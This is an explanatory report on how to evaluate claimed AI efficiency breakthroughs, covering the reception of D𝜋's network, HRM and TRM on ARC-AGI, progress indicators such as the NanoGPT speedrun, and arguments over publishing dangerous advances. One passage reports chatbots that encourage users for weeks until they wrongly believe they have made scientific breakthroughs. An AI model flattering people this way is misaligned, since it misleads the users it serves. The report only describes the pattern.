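Readers found that the claim to be state of the art was wrong. A method called ladder networks had reached 99.43% on the same test in 2015, and two other methods had reached 99.36% and 99.21%. An accuracy of 98.9% means 110 mistakes in 10,000 images, almost twice the 57 that ladder networks made. D𝜋 answered that these methods refined backpropagation, while he was proposing a new starting point that people could refine later. He compared his result with the 98.75% reached by backpropagation alone, which is a reasonable comparison for a new idea but supports a much smaller claim than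 state of the art.

The next test used Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset with the same format and number of categories as MNIST but with images of clothing. A reader suggested it because nearly every method works on MNIST, including ones that fail on anything slightly more complicated. With D𝜋's original settings, accuracy fluctuated between 21% and 49% over the first 400,000 training steps. After almost 60 million steps, it still fluctuated between 50% and 69%. The reader who ran the test concluded that the algorithm did poorly on anything harder than MNIST.

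D𝜋 then changed two settings that control how selective the learning is. Accuracy rose above 88% within a few million steps and eventually reached about 90%, so the initial failure had mostly come from the settings. A conventional network with 230,000 parameters and no convolutions had scored 88.33%, and D𝜋 asked whether he had set a new record. But he had adjusted the settings while watching the test score, which tends to inflate the result, and 88.33% was a weak record. D𝜋 thought conventional networks should be able to get near 90% and that nobody had bothered to try. With convolutions, the best programs scored above 96%.

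People drew different conclusions. One reader liked the method's resemblance to biology but predicted that it would not match the best conventional networks, even after tuning and scaling up. Another had seen many brain-inspired models appear and then be forgotten. A third said that only a method faster than existing ones would get their full attention. Someone replied that a new approach can be worth studying before anyone has had time to make it fast. Defenders thought that critics who brought up convolutions had missed the point of shuffling the pixels. One commenter asked whether there was a procedure for responsibly disclosing a fundamental advance.

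More tests of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement, because the sceptics wanted to know whether the method was better than existing ones, while the defenders wanted to know whether it could become better. On the evidence it wasn't better, but nobody measured how its performance changed with size on a demanding task. D𝜋 commented that he had tried CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, and that the method gave bad results there without additions. He declined to tune it for more datasets, saying that this was not the point. The sceptics had the stronger case, but they had not shown that the idea was worthless.

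### The small recursive models of 2025

The two puzzle-solving networks of 2025 had a very different reception. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 examples. Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

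Wang and colleagues explained the result by comparing the model to the brain. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, and the fast one runs several steps for each step of the slow one. Wang and colleagues called HRM "a transformative advancement toward universal computation". Posts about the paper on X got more than four million views.

ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, checked the model because it was so popular and unusual. Its August 2025 report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32% on puzzles that Sapient had never seen. That was lower than the published figure, but a model that had only memorised the public puzzles would probably have scored 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

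ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to see what produced the score. Replacing the slow and fast modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the replacement. An outer loop that received little attention in the original paper mattered much more. After each attempt, HRM continues from where it left off, up to 16 times, and in training it is corrected after each one. Going from one attempt to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The result was therefore real, but the brain-inspired modules contributed little to it.

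The analysis also showed how narrow the model was. HRM gets one grid and an identification number for the puzzle, rather than the puzzle's examples and question together. It learns what each number means by training on that puzzle's examples beforehand. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the 400 puzzles in the test, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. This wasn't cheating, because the training data didn't include the answers to the test questions. But HRM needs a training run before it can attempt a new puzzle and a chatbot doesn't, so their scores measure different abilities.

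In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published a simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It drops the biological argument and uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The network keeps a proposed answer and working notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and training took about three days on four H100 chips. Samsung is a huge company, but many university groups could afford that much training. ARC Prize gave the paper its $50,000 first prize for 2025. In the contest for the highest score, held on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning team got 24.0%.

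TRM has HRM's limitations too. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a publicly released copy that scores 40%. To reach that score, the program attempts 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and takes the most common answer. With a single attempt it scored 29.25%, and with the wrong identification numbers it scored zero. Repeated revision added little once the model was trained, since accuracy was already 38.25% after the first of four rounds, but it may have helped during training.

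Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM can solve extremely hard puzzles yet fail on one with a single unknown cell.

Others soon built on the two models. In December 2025, *Universal Reasoning Model* reported higher scores on both benchmarks, with twice as many layers as TRM and, according to Glass and colleagues, twice as much training. In November 2026, Glass and colleagues published STRM, which merges TRM's answer and notes into a single state in which some parts change quickly and others slowly.

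| Model | Described by | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Wang and colleagues | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | Jolicoeur-Martineau | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| URM | *Universal Reasoning Model* | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| STRM | Glass and colleagues | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The developers reported these figures themselves, using public puzzles. URM was allowed one answer per puzzle and the others were allowed two, so URM's lead is, if anything, larger than it looks, but URM also used more computation.

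Researchers still disagree about why the models work. Several 2026 studies found the division into two levels unnecessary, but when Jolicoeur-Martineau removed it, accuracy on difficult sudokus fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues also removed it and got 55%. When they then made parts of the state change at different speeds, the single-state network reached 91%. If the score falls when a component is removed, the network was using that component, but something simpler might work as well.

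Much of this work is still about puzzles, although some researchers are applying similar loops to language models. Both models have turned out to be a useful research direction, which nobody has shown for D𝜋's network. They also had the major advantages of a well-known benchmark with hidden questions and an organisation willing to investigate what produced the score, whereas D𝜋 had a few volunteers on a forum.

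### Checking a claim

These cases suggest a sequence of checks, roughly in order of cost.

The easiest check is to reproduce the result. Running the author's code catches simple mistakes and fraud. Rewriting the method from its description takes longer but also shows whether the description is complete (D𝜋's was not). Either way, the checker should repeat the run with different random starting numbers, because a single run can give a misleading result. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice on mazes with identical settings, one finished model solved 72.1% of the test mazes and the other 93.8%.

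Next, the checker should compare the method with the best existing method, given the same data, compute and tuning effort. In the maze tests, for example, researchers had made extra training mazes by flipping and rotating the originals along with their solutions. But a maze can have several shortest paths, and the program that generated the test answers followed a fixed rule for choosing among them. A flipped solution often broke that rule, so TRM was learning from answers that would be marked wrong in the test. Correcting this raised TRM's best average score from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, slightly above STRM's 94.2%. If Glass and colleagues had corrected only their own model's training data, STRM would have appeared to be about nine points better.

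Glass and colleagues also retrained three rival models on the same 1,000 sudokus STRM had used. The rivals' published scores were between 94% and 98%, but their best averages after retraining were 73.6%, 71.1% and 20.5%. Two of the published results had relied on more training puzzles, and the third on about 100 times as much computation per answer. The comparison may be somewhat harsh, because the rivals were run with settings their developers had chosen for other conditions. It still shows that published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

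Fair baselines sometimes take too long to train. The model in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) took five days to train on ARC-AGI with eight gaming graphics cards. Training an older looped transformer for comparison would have taken about 97 days, so the researchers left it out.

Testing a method on a harder task shows whether it works outside the conditions its inventor tuned it for. A version of TRM that replaces attention with a simpler operation scored 87.4% on sudokus, compared with 74.7% for the standard version, but solved none of the mazes. The harder task should therefore differ from the original in kind, not only in difficulty. A checker who gets a bad first result should try other settings before giving up, as D𝜋's experience with Fashion-MNIST shows.

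The last check is to measure the method at several scales. This is the only one that can catch a scale-dependent advance, and it needs at least three sizes of training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method is 0.9 times as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.2 times at 10¹⁸ and 1.6 times at 10¹⁹. Someone who tried only the smallest size would reject it. But its advantage is growing by a third with every tenfold increase in compute, and if that continued to 10²⁵ FLOP it would reach

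1.6 × (4/3)⁶ ≈ 9.

A hobbyist could afford to run both methods at all three sizes, which would cost less than $600 at the price NanoColibri's volunteers paid, before any repeats or tuning. The weakness is the extrapolation, because the result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the advantage really grew by 15% per step instead of a third, the final figure would be about 3.7, and if it grew by half, about 18. Small experiments can show that a method deserves a larger test, but somebody with far more compute has to run that test.

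### How much a passed test proves

Most claimed breakthroughs are wrong, so even a good test lets through more false claims than true ones. An illustrative calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 claimed advances is real, and that a test passes 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Each pass multiplies the odds that a claim is real by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. After n independent tests, all passed, the odds are

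(1/999) × 18ⁿ.

The same calculation for 100,000 claims looks like this:

| Tests passed | Real advances remaining | False claims remaining | Chance that a remaining claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | about 2% |
| 2 | 81 | 250 | about 25% |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | about 85% |

One impressive result should therefore convince almost nobody that an advance is real, but three should convince most people. However, requiring a pass on all three tests also rejects 27 of the 100 real advances.

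The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but they seldom are. A mistake that helps a false claim pass one test often helps it pass the next, because the same person has used the same code, kind of data and flawed comparison. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST share a format and a size, and D𝜋 tuned the network for both. Sudokus, mazes and ARC puzzles are all small grids with exact answers. Suppose that a false claim that has passed the first test has a 50% chance of passing each later one, instead of 5%. Each later pass then multiplies the odds that the claim is real by only 1.8, and after three passes the chance that it is real is about 5% instead of 85%. One test by someone else on new data can therefore be stronger evidence than several by the inventor.

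A failed test can also be weaker evidence than it seems. With the original numbers, failing reduces the odds that a method is an advance by about nine-tenths. But an advance that depends on scale might pass a small test only 30% of the time. Failing would then reduce the odds by only about a quarter, so an observer who suspected that the method depended on scale would have little reason to change their mind.

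### Mistaken breakthroughs made with chatbots

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the true one depends on who is making the claims. Chatbots have probably lowered it. Many people now spend weeks developing a theory with a chatbot that encourages them, and end up believing they have made a scientific breakthrough. By 2025 this was common enough for a LessWrong user to write a guide for people in that position, advising them to turn the idea into a precise hypothesis, write down its predictions in advance, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

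These claims are harder to dismiss at a glance than older amateur theories. Readers could once judge a theory partly by whether its author knew the vocabulary, cited the right papers and wrote clearly, but chatbots can now supply all of that for a bad idea as easily as for a good one. They don't automatically supply a result that someone else can check. D𝜋's post, which came before the chatbot boom, was unusually good by that standard because it included a program that anyone could run and a number that anyone could compare.

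Rejecting everything made with a chatbot would be a mistake as well, since AI agents now do real research, as they did at Mirendil. Some readers of the guide also thought its standards were too rigid. They argued that useful science can begin with an observation or a new explanation of old data, and that a better question is whether the researcher knows the current state of the field and has done the work to make the idea useful to others. The guide's author largely agreed, but worried that anyone already fooled by a chatbot would think every exception applied to them.

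One reader was working on such a project when the guide came out, and felt humiliated to recognise the description. They had written to experts and had no reply, and thought this was probably because the experts were getting so much nonsense that looked similar. They were unwilling to post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They eventually decided to submit a paper for peer review, because then an expert would have to read it.

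## Which indicators have been proposed?

Checking one claim properly can take weeks, and nobody can do that for every new paper. An easier way to follow a whole field is to use an indicator, a single number, measured the same way each time, that should change when AI improves. The indicators below were mostly designed with the large laboratories in mind, but some would still reflect an advance by a small group, usually after a delay.

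### Compute for a fixed level of performance

The most direct measure of algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Holding that level fixed is difficult because models soon score near the maximum on each benchmark, and two models can be compared only if someone has run both on the same tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. They assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, related by

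score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise from there. The team fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, an old model and a new one that never took the same test end up on the same scale. GPT-4 (March 2023) comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

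A second equation connects capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(F) + q

Here F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and q is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe, so differences between them should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

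e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The plausible range runs from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50. Most of that uncertainty comes from k. The first Llama generation implies a factor of 5, the second 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20, a difference that the team could not explain. Ho's later best guess of tenfold a year fits easily inside the range, as would many other guesses.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could give early warning. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, their method took two or three months to detect the change. But when they generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. If, for illustration, a real doubling happened in one period out of ten and the method always caught it, less than a quarter of alarms would be correct.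 The team recommends treating alarms as a reason to investigate further.

On real data, the method found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the team's threshold of 2, so it would not have triggered an alarm even though the acceleration may have been real.

This indicator captures very little independent research. The team left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and hobbyists rarely run more than one or two. The indicator also cannot detect a method until someone has used it in a widely tested model. The second equation assumes that better methods save the same factor at every scale, but the work of Gundlach and colleagues on the Transformer contradicts this. If a small group invented an important method, the indicator would probably move only after a company had trained and released a model with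 it and two or three more months of scores had come in.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies calculate a similar figure themselves. Most of the team did the work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Their metric is the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a given result, ideally for both training and running a model. A company knows exactly how much compute it used, while outsiders often have to guess, and it could see a gain before releasing anything. There is no industry-wide value yet because the calculations still have to be done.

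Chan and colleagues point out a large gap in the metric. The cost of scoring 50% on a test could fall every year while the best possible score stayed at 75%. The metric also can't separate better methods from better data or larger training runs, and companies that are behind have a reason not to report it. It tracks independent research only indirectly. If a company copied a hobbyist's method, the company's efficiency would improve, but the metric would not show where the improvement came from.

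### Money for a fixed score

A training run's cost in dollars is easier to count than its FLOP. Karpathy's nanochat has a public leaderboard for the training time needed to beat GPT-2's CORE score. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, that time excludes testing and logging. In a note that Willison (2026) reposted, Karpathy estimates that the cost of reaching GPT-2's score fell roughly 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to January 2026, when a run cost $73.

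The price of a training run depends on chip rents as well as training methods. The January price works out to $3 an hour for each of eight chips. If rents fell to $2, the same run would cost $49, and the indicator would show a one-third improvement without any advance in methods. That change is relevant to tracking who can afford to build what, but recording compute as well would help readers who are looking for new methods. The January run used about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

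Another version of this indicator fixes the budget and tracks the score, as in the comparison between Vergnes's $998 model and the earlier nanochat model. The main strength of both versions is that independent researchers can afford to enter. Their weakness is that GPT-2, the target, is so far behind current models that a method could make it much cheaper to reproduce without helping anyone at the frontier.

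### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is the indicator closest to independent research, because outsiders produce most of what it measures. It grew out of another Karpathy project, code that Willison (2024) reported could train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20 on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. The same job took 45 minutes on eight H100s, and that time became the contest's baseline. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, keeps its rules and records in *modded-nanogpt*, a public code repository.

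Entrants compete for the fastest time to train a language model on eight H100s. The model trains on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on a held-out portion reaches 3.28. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 4%, which is good given that there are some 50,000 possible tokens.

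*Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, by a developer called BlinkDL, preserves the rules as they stood in November 2024. Entrants could change anything, including how much data the model processed at once, as long as they met three conditions. They had to leave the training and validation data unchanged, use no more than 124 million parameters for each token, and reach the target loss. The rules suggested aiming for a loss of 3.278 to leave a small margin for chance variation.

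| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | newer network components, better learning rate |
| early October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.2 min | shortcuts between layers, many small changes |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | more of the same |
| autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | more of the same |
| by September 2026 | 67.6 s | dozens of small gains |
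| September 2026 | 39.9 s | six changes submitted together |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Brunborg's lookup table |

The early gains came mainly from learning more from each token. Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens, and by 8 November 2024 the record run used 1.7 billion, a reduction by a factor of 5.9. Training time fell by almost the same factor, 5.8.

Muon, the best-known product of the contest, is a rule for adjusting parameters. Ordinary rules can change a layer mostly in a few dominant directions. Muon evens out the proposed change so that weaker directions also have an effect. According to the page that BlinkDL preserved, this made training about 1.5 times as efficient in its use of text and added less than 2% to the running time. Jordan and others had worked out many of the details in an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that D𝜋 also tried.

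Improvements became smaller from 2025. Brunborg lists every record since that January, and most cut the time by less than 3%. Many came from engineering, such as storing numbers with fewer digits or rewriting a calculation so that the chip wastes less time. Some needed no new idea, as in July 2025, when installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software most people use to train networks, saved four seconds. The record also rose from 176 to 180.8 seconds when the organisers changed the timing method and then the software version.

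Several changes together cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. Early in training, the program compared the right token with a sample of the alternatives instead of all of them. The network had fewer layers and did more of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. A new set of rules, called ANVIL, adjusted the parameters. The program also recorded a whole training step in advance, so the chips could replay it without waiting for instructions. A table with 84.6 million rows stored learned information about short sequences of tokens.

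Brunborg took the last idea much further. He used the machine's mostly idle ordinary processors to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens had followed each short sequence. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints improved predictions most on text that occurs only a few times, such as passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*. On these passages, a model without hints gave the right token a typical probability of 1% to 3%, while Brunborg's gave it 83% to 97%. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

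Brunborg calls the resulting 6.7 seconds a world record, but that claim comes from his own chart as an entrant, not from the organisers, so 39.9 seconds is the safer figure to quote. His list omits a 9.65-second entry from the same month, which suggests that the project had not accepted that entry by 28 October.

### What the speedrun record stands for

The speedrun measures only how quickly a program reaches a loss of 3.28 on one body of text. People follow it because they take it as a measure of how efficiently a network can learn language. It was a good proxy for that in 2024 and has since become a worse one, though nobody has cheated.

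The lookup tables show how this happened. A small table for pairs of tokens cut the record from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds, one of the larger gains of its period. Later entrants refined it, followed by the table with 84.6 million rows and then Brunborg's 37 billion tokens. A limit on the parameters used for each token barely restricts such tables, because the program reads only a few rows at a time. The rule against changing the training data doesn't obviously forbid them either. The network may still train on the permitted text, but the whole system has drawn on several times more text than Karpathy's original run. Its low loss comes from both what the network learned and what the system can look up.

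Other entries improved the test result more than they improved the model. One saved a quarter of a second by making the network ignore, during validation only, tokens that could not follow the previous one. Several let the network use text from further back during validation than in training. These tricks are sensible in a race, but an observer of AI progress should discount them.

A single entry can also distort the trend. Going from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds in about 2.3 years is a 68-fold improvement, or roughly sixfold a year. That matches the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, although the two figures measure different things. Adding the 6.7-second run makes it 400-fold, or twelvefold a year, but that increase comes from one lookup table and does not show that AI progress has doubled in speed.

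Some of the methods also work on larger models. In October 2024 the contest's organisers scaled the then-current version up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. Training it to match that model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code, a 2.5-fold saving. At 124 million parameters the same version was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's. The advantage was therefore somewhat smaller in the model twelve times larger, though the two comparisons used different targets. The organisers acknowledged that some speedrun methods were unlikely to scale.

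Nanochat offers another test, since Karpathy adopted many of the contest's improvements there for a model that Vergnes lists at about 561 million parameters. Of those improvements, Muon has been used at the largest scale. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Nine months earlier Muon had been an entry in a hobby contest, and anyone following the speedrun could have read the code. They would also have seen dozens of other entries that led nowhere, and the record times would have done little to distinguish Muon from them. The evidence for Brunborg's hints so far comes from one small model. A large model can already predict common phrases, so the hints would probably help it less with those, but they might still help with rare text.

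The contest can also miss good ideas. BlinkDL entered RWKV, an alternative to the Transformer. It reached a loss of 3.2715, which met the target, but BlinkDL called the implementation inefficient and asked expert programmers for help. Judging entries by speed favours designs that people have spent years optimising for Nvidia's chips. The runs are also so small (about 10¹⁸ FLOP in late 2024) that an advance that helps only at larger scales could easily look worthless.

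Contests with other rules help show which gains are general. Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* describes a contest that OpenAI ran in March and April 2026 with $1 million in computing credits. The whole model had to fit in 16 megabytes, which ruled out a table built from 37 billion tokens, and train within ten minutes on eight H100s. A third contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun, limits the amount of training text. A method that wins under all three sets of rules is more likely to be a real advance than one that exploits a single rule.

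The speedrun is now also used to test how well AI agents do research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned 19 past improvements into tasks in which an agent starts from the previous record's code and tries to reproduce the next step. The company Prime Intellect let agents compete on a version of the contest that focuses on the rule for adjusting parameters. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days. GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. In an earlier round, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods but poor at inventing new ones, and that they needed new human records to keep improving. If agents come to produce most entries, a faster record might reflect only more spending on agent runs.

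### How far others are behind

A lag is the time others take to match what the best models can do. It is easy to estimate on Ho and colleagues' scale by dividing the gap between models by the yearly rate of progress. The ten best models on that scale lay within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months at 0.55 units a year. Using the same kind of scale, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall.

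That figure gives little direct information about independent research, because the strongest open-weight models come from well-funded companies. The lag for small budgets is far longer. *Speedrunning GPT3* came close to the quality of a 2020 model in 2026, for up to $10,000. The speedrun's $233 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag more than five years after OpenAI announced GPT-2. By this measure, someone with a few thousand dollars is five or six years behind.

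The open-weight lag also matters to small groups because they can start from a downloaded model. Someone who found a much better way to improve an existing model might go from years behind to months behind without training one from scratch.

The lag, or the time small developers take to match a leading model, is unknown for the newest models because they have not yet been matched. Averaging only the completed cases leaves out the ones that may take longest, so the lag looks shorter than it is. A falling lag is also ambiguous, since small developers may have found better methods or trained on a stronger model's outputs, or the leaders may have slowed down. If a small group invented an ability that no large laboratory had, there would be no earlier model to measure the lag from.

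### Adoption, hiring and silence

Of the other signs that researchers take an idea seriously, adoption is the most convincing, because a company that uses a method in an expensive training run has risked its own money on it. Adoption is also slow. RoPE took nearly two years to get from its inventors' paper to Meta's first Llama model, and Muon took about nine months to reach Kimi K2. The large laboratories seldom say which methods they use, so an observer could miss the most important cases.

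Hiring data may give an earlier signal. Chan and colleagues suggest counting AI researchers at the leading companies and recording their seniority and a proxy for each one's output, such as salary or compute budget. Outsiders can estimate some of this from sites such as LinkedIn. They mainly propose the count as a sign of automation, since a company whose AI does the research may need fewer people. But headcount also depends on funding and company strategy, and it could rise before it falls, because people become more valuable while AI still needs their direction.

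For independent research, individual job moves would be more informative than totals. Several companies trying to hire the inventor of an obscure method would suggest that someone had tested the method privately and liked the result. Investment can be an even earlier sign. Business news about Mirendil's fundraising gave readers a reason to watch the company before it had a product. Neither sign would reveal a researcher like D𝜋, who worked alone.

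A halt in publication has revealed secret research at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Flyorov could draw that conclusion because the field was small and he knew whose papers to expect. Machine learning has tens of thousands of authors, and most who stop publishing have changed jobs or lost interest. Many have joined a large laboratory, so their silence is not evidence of research outside one. It would be stronger evidence if several specialists in one narrow topic stopped publishing at the same time. This method would miss anyone who has never published.

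An observer who wants early warning of independent work has to accept noisy signals such as speedrun records, because the more reliable signals appear after a large developer has acted.

| Indicator | What it detects | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for a fixed capability (Ho and colleagues) | efficiency gains in widely tested models | two or three months after enough models appear | small models with few scores; gains that depend on scale |
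| Compute efficiency reported by companies (Chan and colleagues) | gains inside a company, perhaps before release | depends on reporting; not yet in use | where a method came from; higher best scores |
| Money for a fixed score (nanochat) | cheaper training of a GPT-2-level model | days to weeks after an entry | anything that helps only stronger models; confuses rents with methods |
| NanoGPT speedrun | new methods from outsiders, with code | days to weeks after an entry | methods that need scale or lack fast software; rewards exploiting the rules |
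| Lag of open-weight models | how soon anyone can download a given capability | months | new abilities that the leaders lack |
| Lag of small budgets | what a few thousand dollars can build from scratch | years | small groups that start from a downloaded model |
| Adoption by large developers | methods that work at scale | nine months to two years in two known cases | unpublished use |
| Hiring and investment | people whom others think promising | possibly before any result | people working alone |
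| Researchers who stop publishing | work that may have become secret | months, since papers appear irregularly | people who never published; most silences have ordinary causes |

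## Should an independent researcher publish an advance?

In *What should an Einstein-like figure in Machine Learning do?*, Razied asked LessWrong readers what an unknown researcher should do with an extreme, hypothetical advance to benefit humanity. The researcher has found a few tricks that train neural networks 10,000 times faster. The tricks also work on larger networks and would let one person train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 on a home computer in a few weeks.

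GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Tricks that cut this by a factor of 10,000 would reduce it to 3 × 10¹⁹, about three times the compute NanoColibri's volunteers used for around $200. If methods improve about tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the tricks would equal four years of the whole field's progress in one step.

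Razied ruled out publishing because it would probably put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, within reach of a large project. The researcher could instead say nothing and hope that nobody else made the same discovery, or secretly help OpenAI get far enough ahead to spend time on safety. Razied also suggested keeping the resulting model secret and letting a committee use it only for research on making AI safe, but admitted that this guaranteed nothing.

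One person said they faced this question themselves, because they had tricks for training systems on small amounts of data much faster than anyone else could. They didn't know whether the tricks put AGI within reach of a large project, since they thought AGI faced bigger obstacles than a 10,000-fold shortage of compute. They then talked to engineers at big technology companies, who were not interested. So they were using the tricks to estimate how much people eat from motion-sensor data, to help prevent obesity. Another reader asked whether the system could compress web text better than GPT-2, which would have been a fair test, but the first person declined to give details.

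This is not enough to tell whether the tricks worked. A researcher in this position should first run the checks described earlier. It is harder to decide what to do if the result holds up.

### The case for silence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard". Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* explains that he meant the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. Many people now use the term for the information itself.

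Tamsin Leake, who works on AI safety, thinks nearly every idea about AI is potentially hazardous to publish. Leake sees a race between people who want to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and people who want to align it, which means getting it to pursue goals that are good for humanity. The builders have more people and money, and Leake thinks they also have the easier task. Leake therefore expects almost any published idea to help the builders more, even if its author meant it to help with alignment.

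Leake rejects most of the usual excuses for publishing, arguing that drawing attention to an already public result does some harm and that even a small push in the wrong direction makes things worse. Ideally, trusted alignment researchers would share their work privately, but Leake says nobody has built a system for that and advises people to keep their ideas to themselves. Leake suggests that anyone who finds this too difficult could stop thinking about AI and take up a video game. Leake accepts that this would also slow alignment research, but thinks it would still improve the odds because alignment needs more years of work.

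Several alignment researchers replied that Leake overestimated the value of ideas. They argued that it is hard to think of anything that improves AI much, and harder to persuade anyone to try it, because the field has far more ideas than it can test. They considered it valuable to know which ideas are correct. This is a good answer to someone worried about a hunch, but it doesn't help the researcher in Razied's question, who has done the experiments and so has that knowledge. One critic accepted this, and said that anyone who found a cheap way to make training more efficient, and confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments, should reconsider publishing.

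Another critic asked where to draw the line, since music generators also attract money to AI, and Alan Turing and Charles Babbage arguably did more to bring about AI than anyone now posting on LessWrong. The critic also thought that people reason badly about things they are afraid to discuss. Leake later said that the post was meant to make people weigh the decision to publish, since many publish without thinking. That aim is much easier to accept than a rule of near-total silence.

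Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and guesses that it is not yet close to producing large gains in capability. But he expects that researchers would start to find ways of making networks more powerful before they understood them well enough to make them safe. At that point he would like the work to continue in private, among people in different organisations who had promised not to use it to advance capabilities. He acknowledges that closing research has real drawbacks and doesn't claim to have a good solution. He also thinks it is much more important to stop publishing work that directly aims at better capabilities, which would include Razied's tricks.

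### When secrecy goes wrong

Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, argues that people in AI safety call far too many ideas dangerous. Beren favoured secrecy at first but changed position after seeing how it worked in practice.

The main problem with keeping an advance secret is that nobody else can correct it. Many times, people told Beren that they had an idea that might greatly advance AI. When Beren eventually heard the idea, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results, and they had not checked. Checking whether an idea is new takes a lot of tedious reading, which seems hardly worth doing for an idea you have decided not to pursue. Even a thorough search will miss most of the failed attempts.

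People also keep ideas secret for the wrong reasons. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks clever and responsible, and nobody can show that a secret idea is worthless. Managers can use the same excuse to avoid explaining their decisions. Beren doubts that a trusted inner circle would solve this, because it would have too many claims to review and would leave out most of the people who will have the next good idea. Einstein would have made no progress if physicists had shared their theories only among professors at a few leading universities.

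Beren would call an idea hazardous only if there was strong experimental evidence for it and it met four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers don't already know about it.
4. It has no use for safety.

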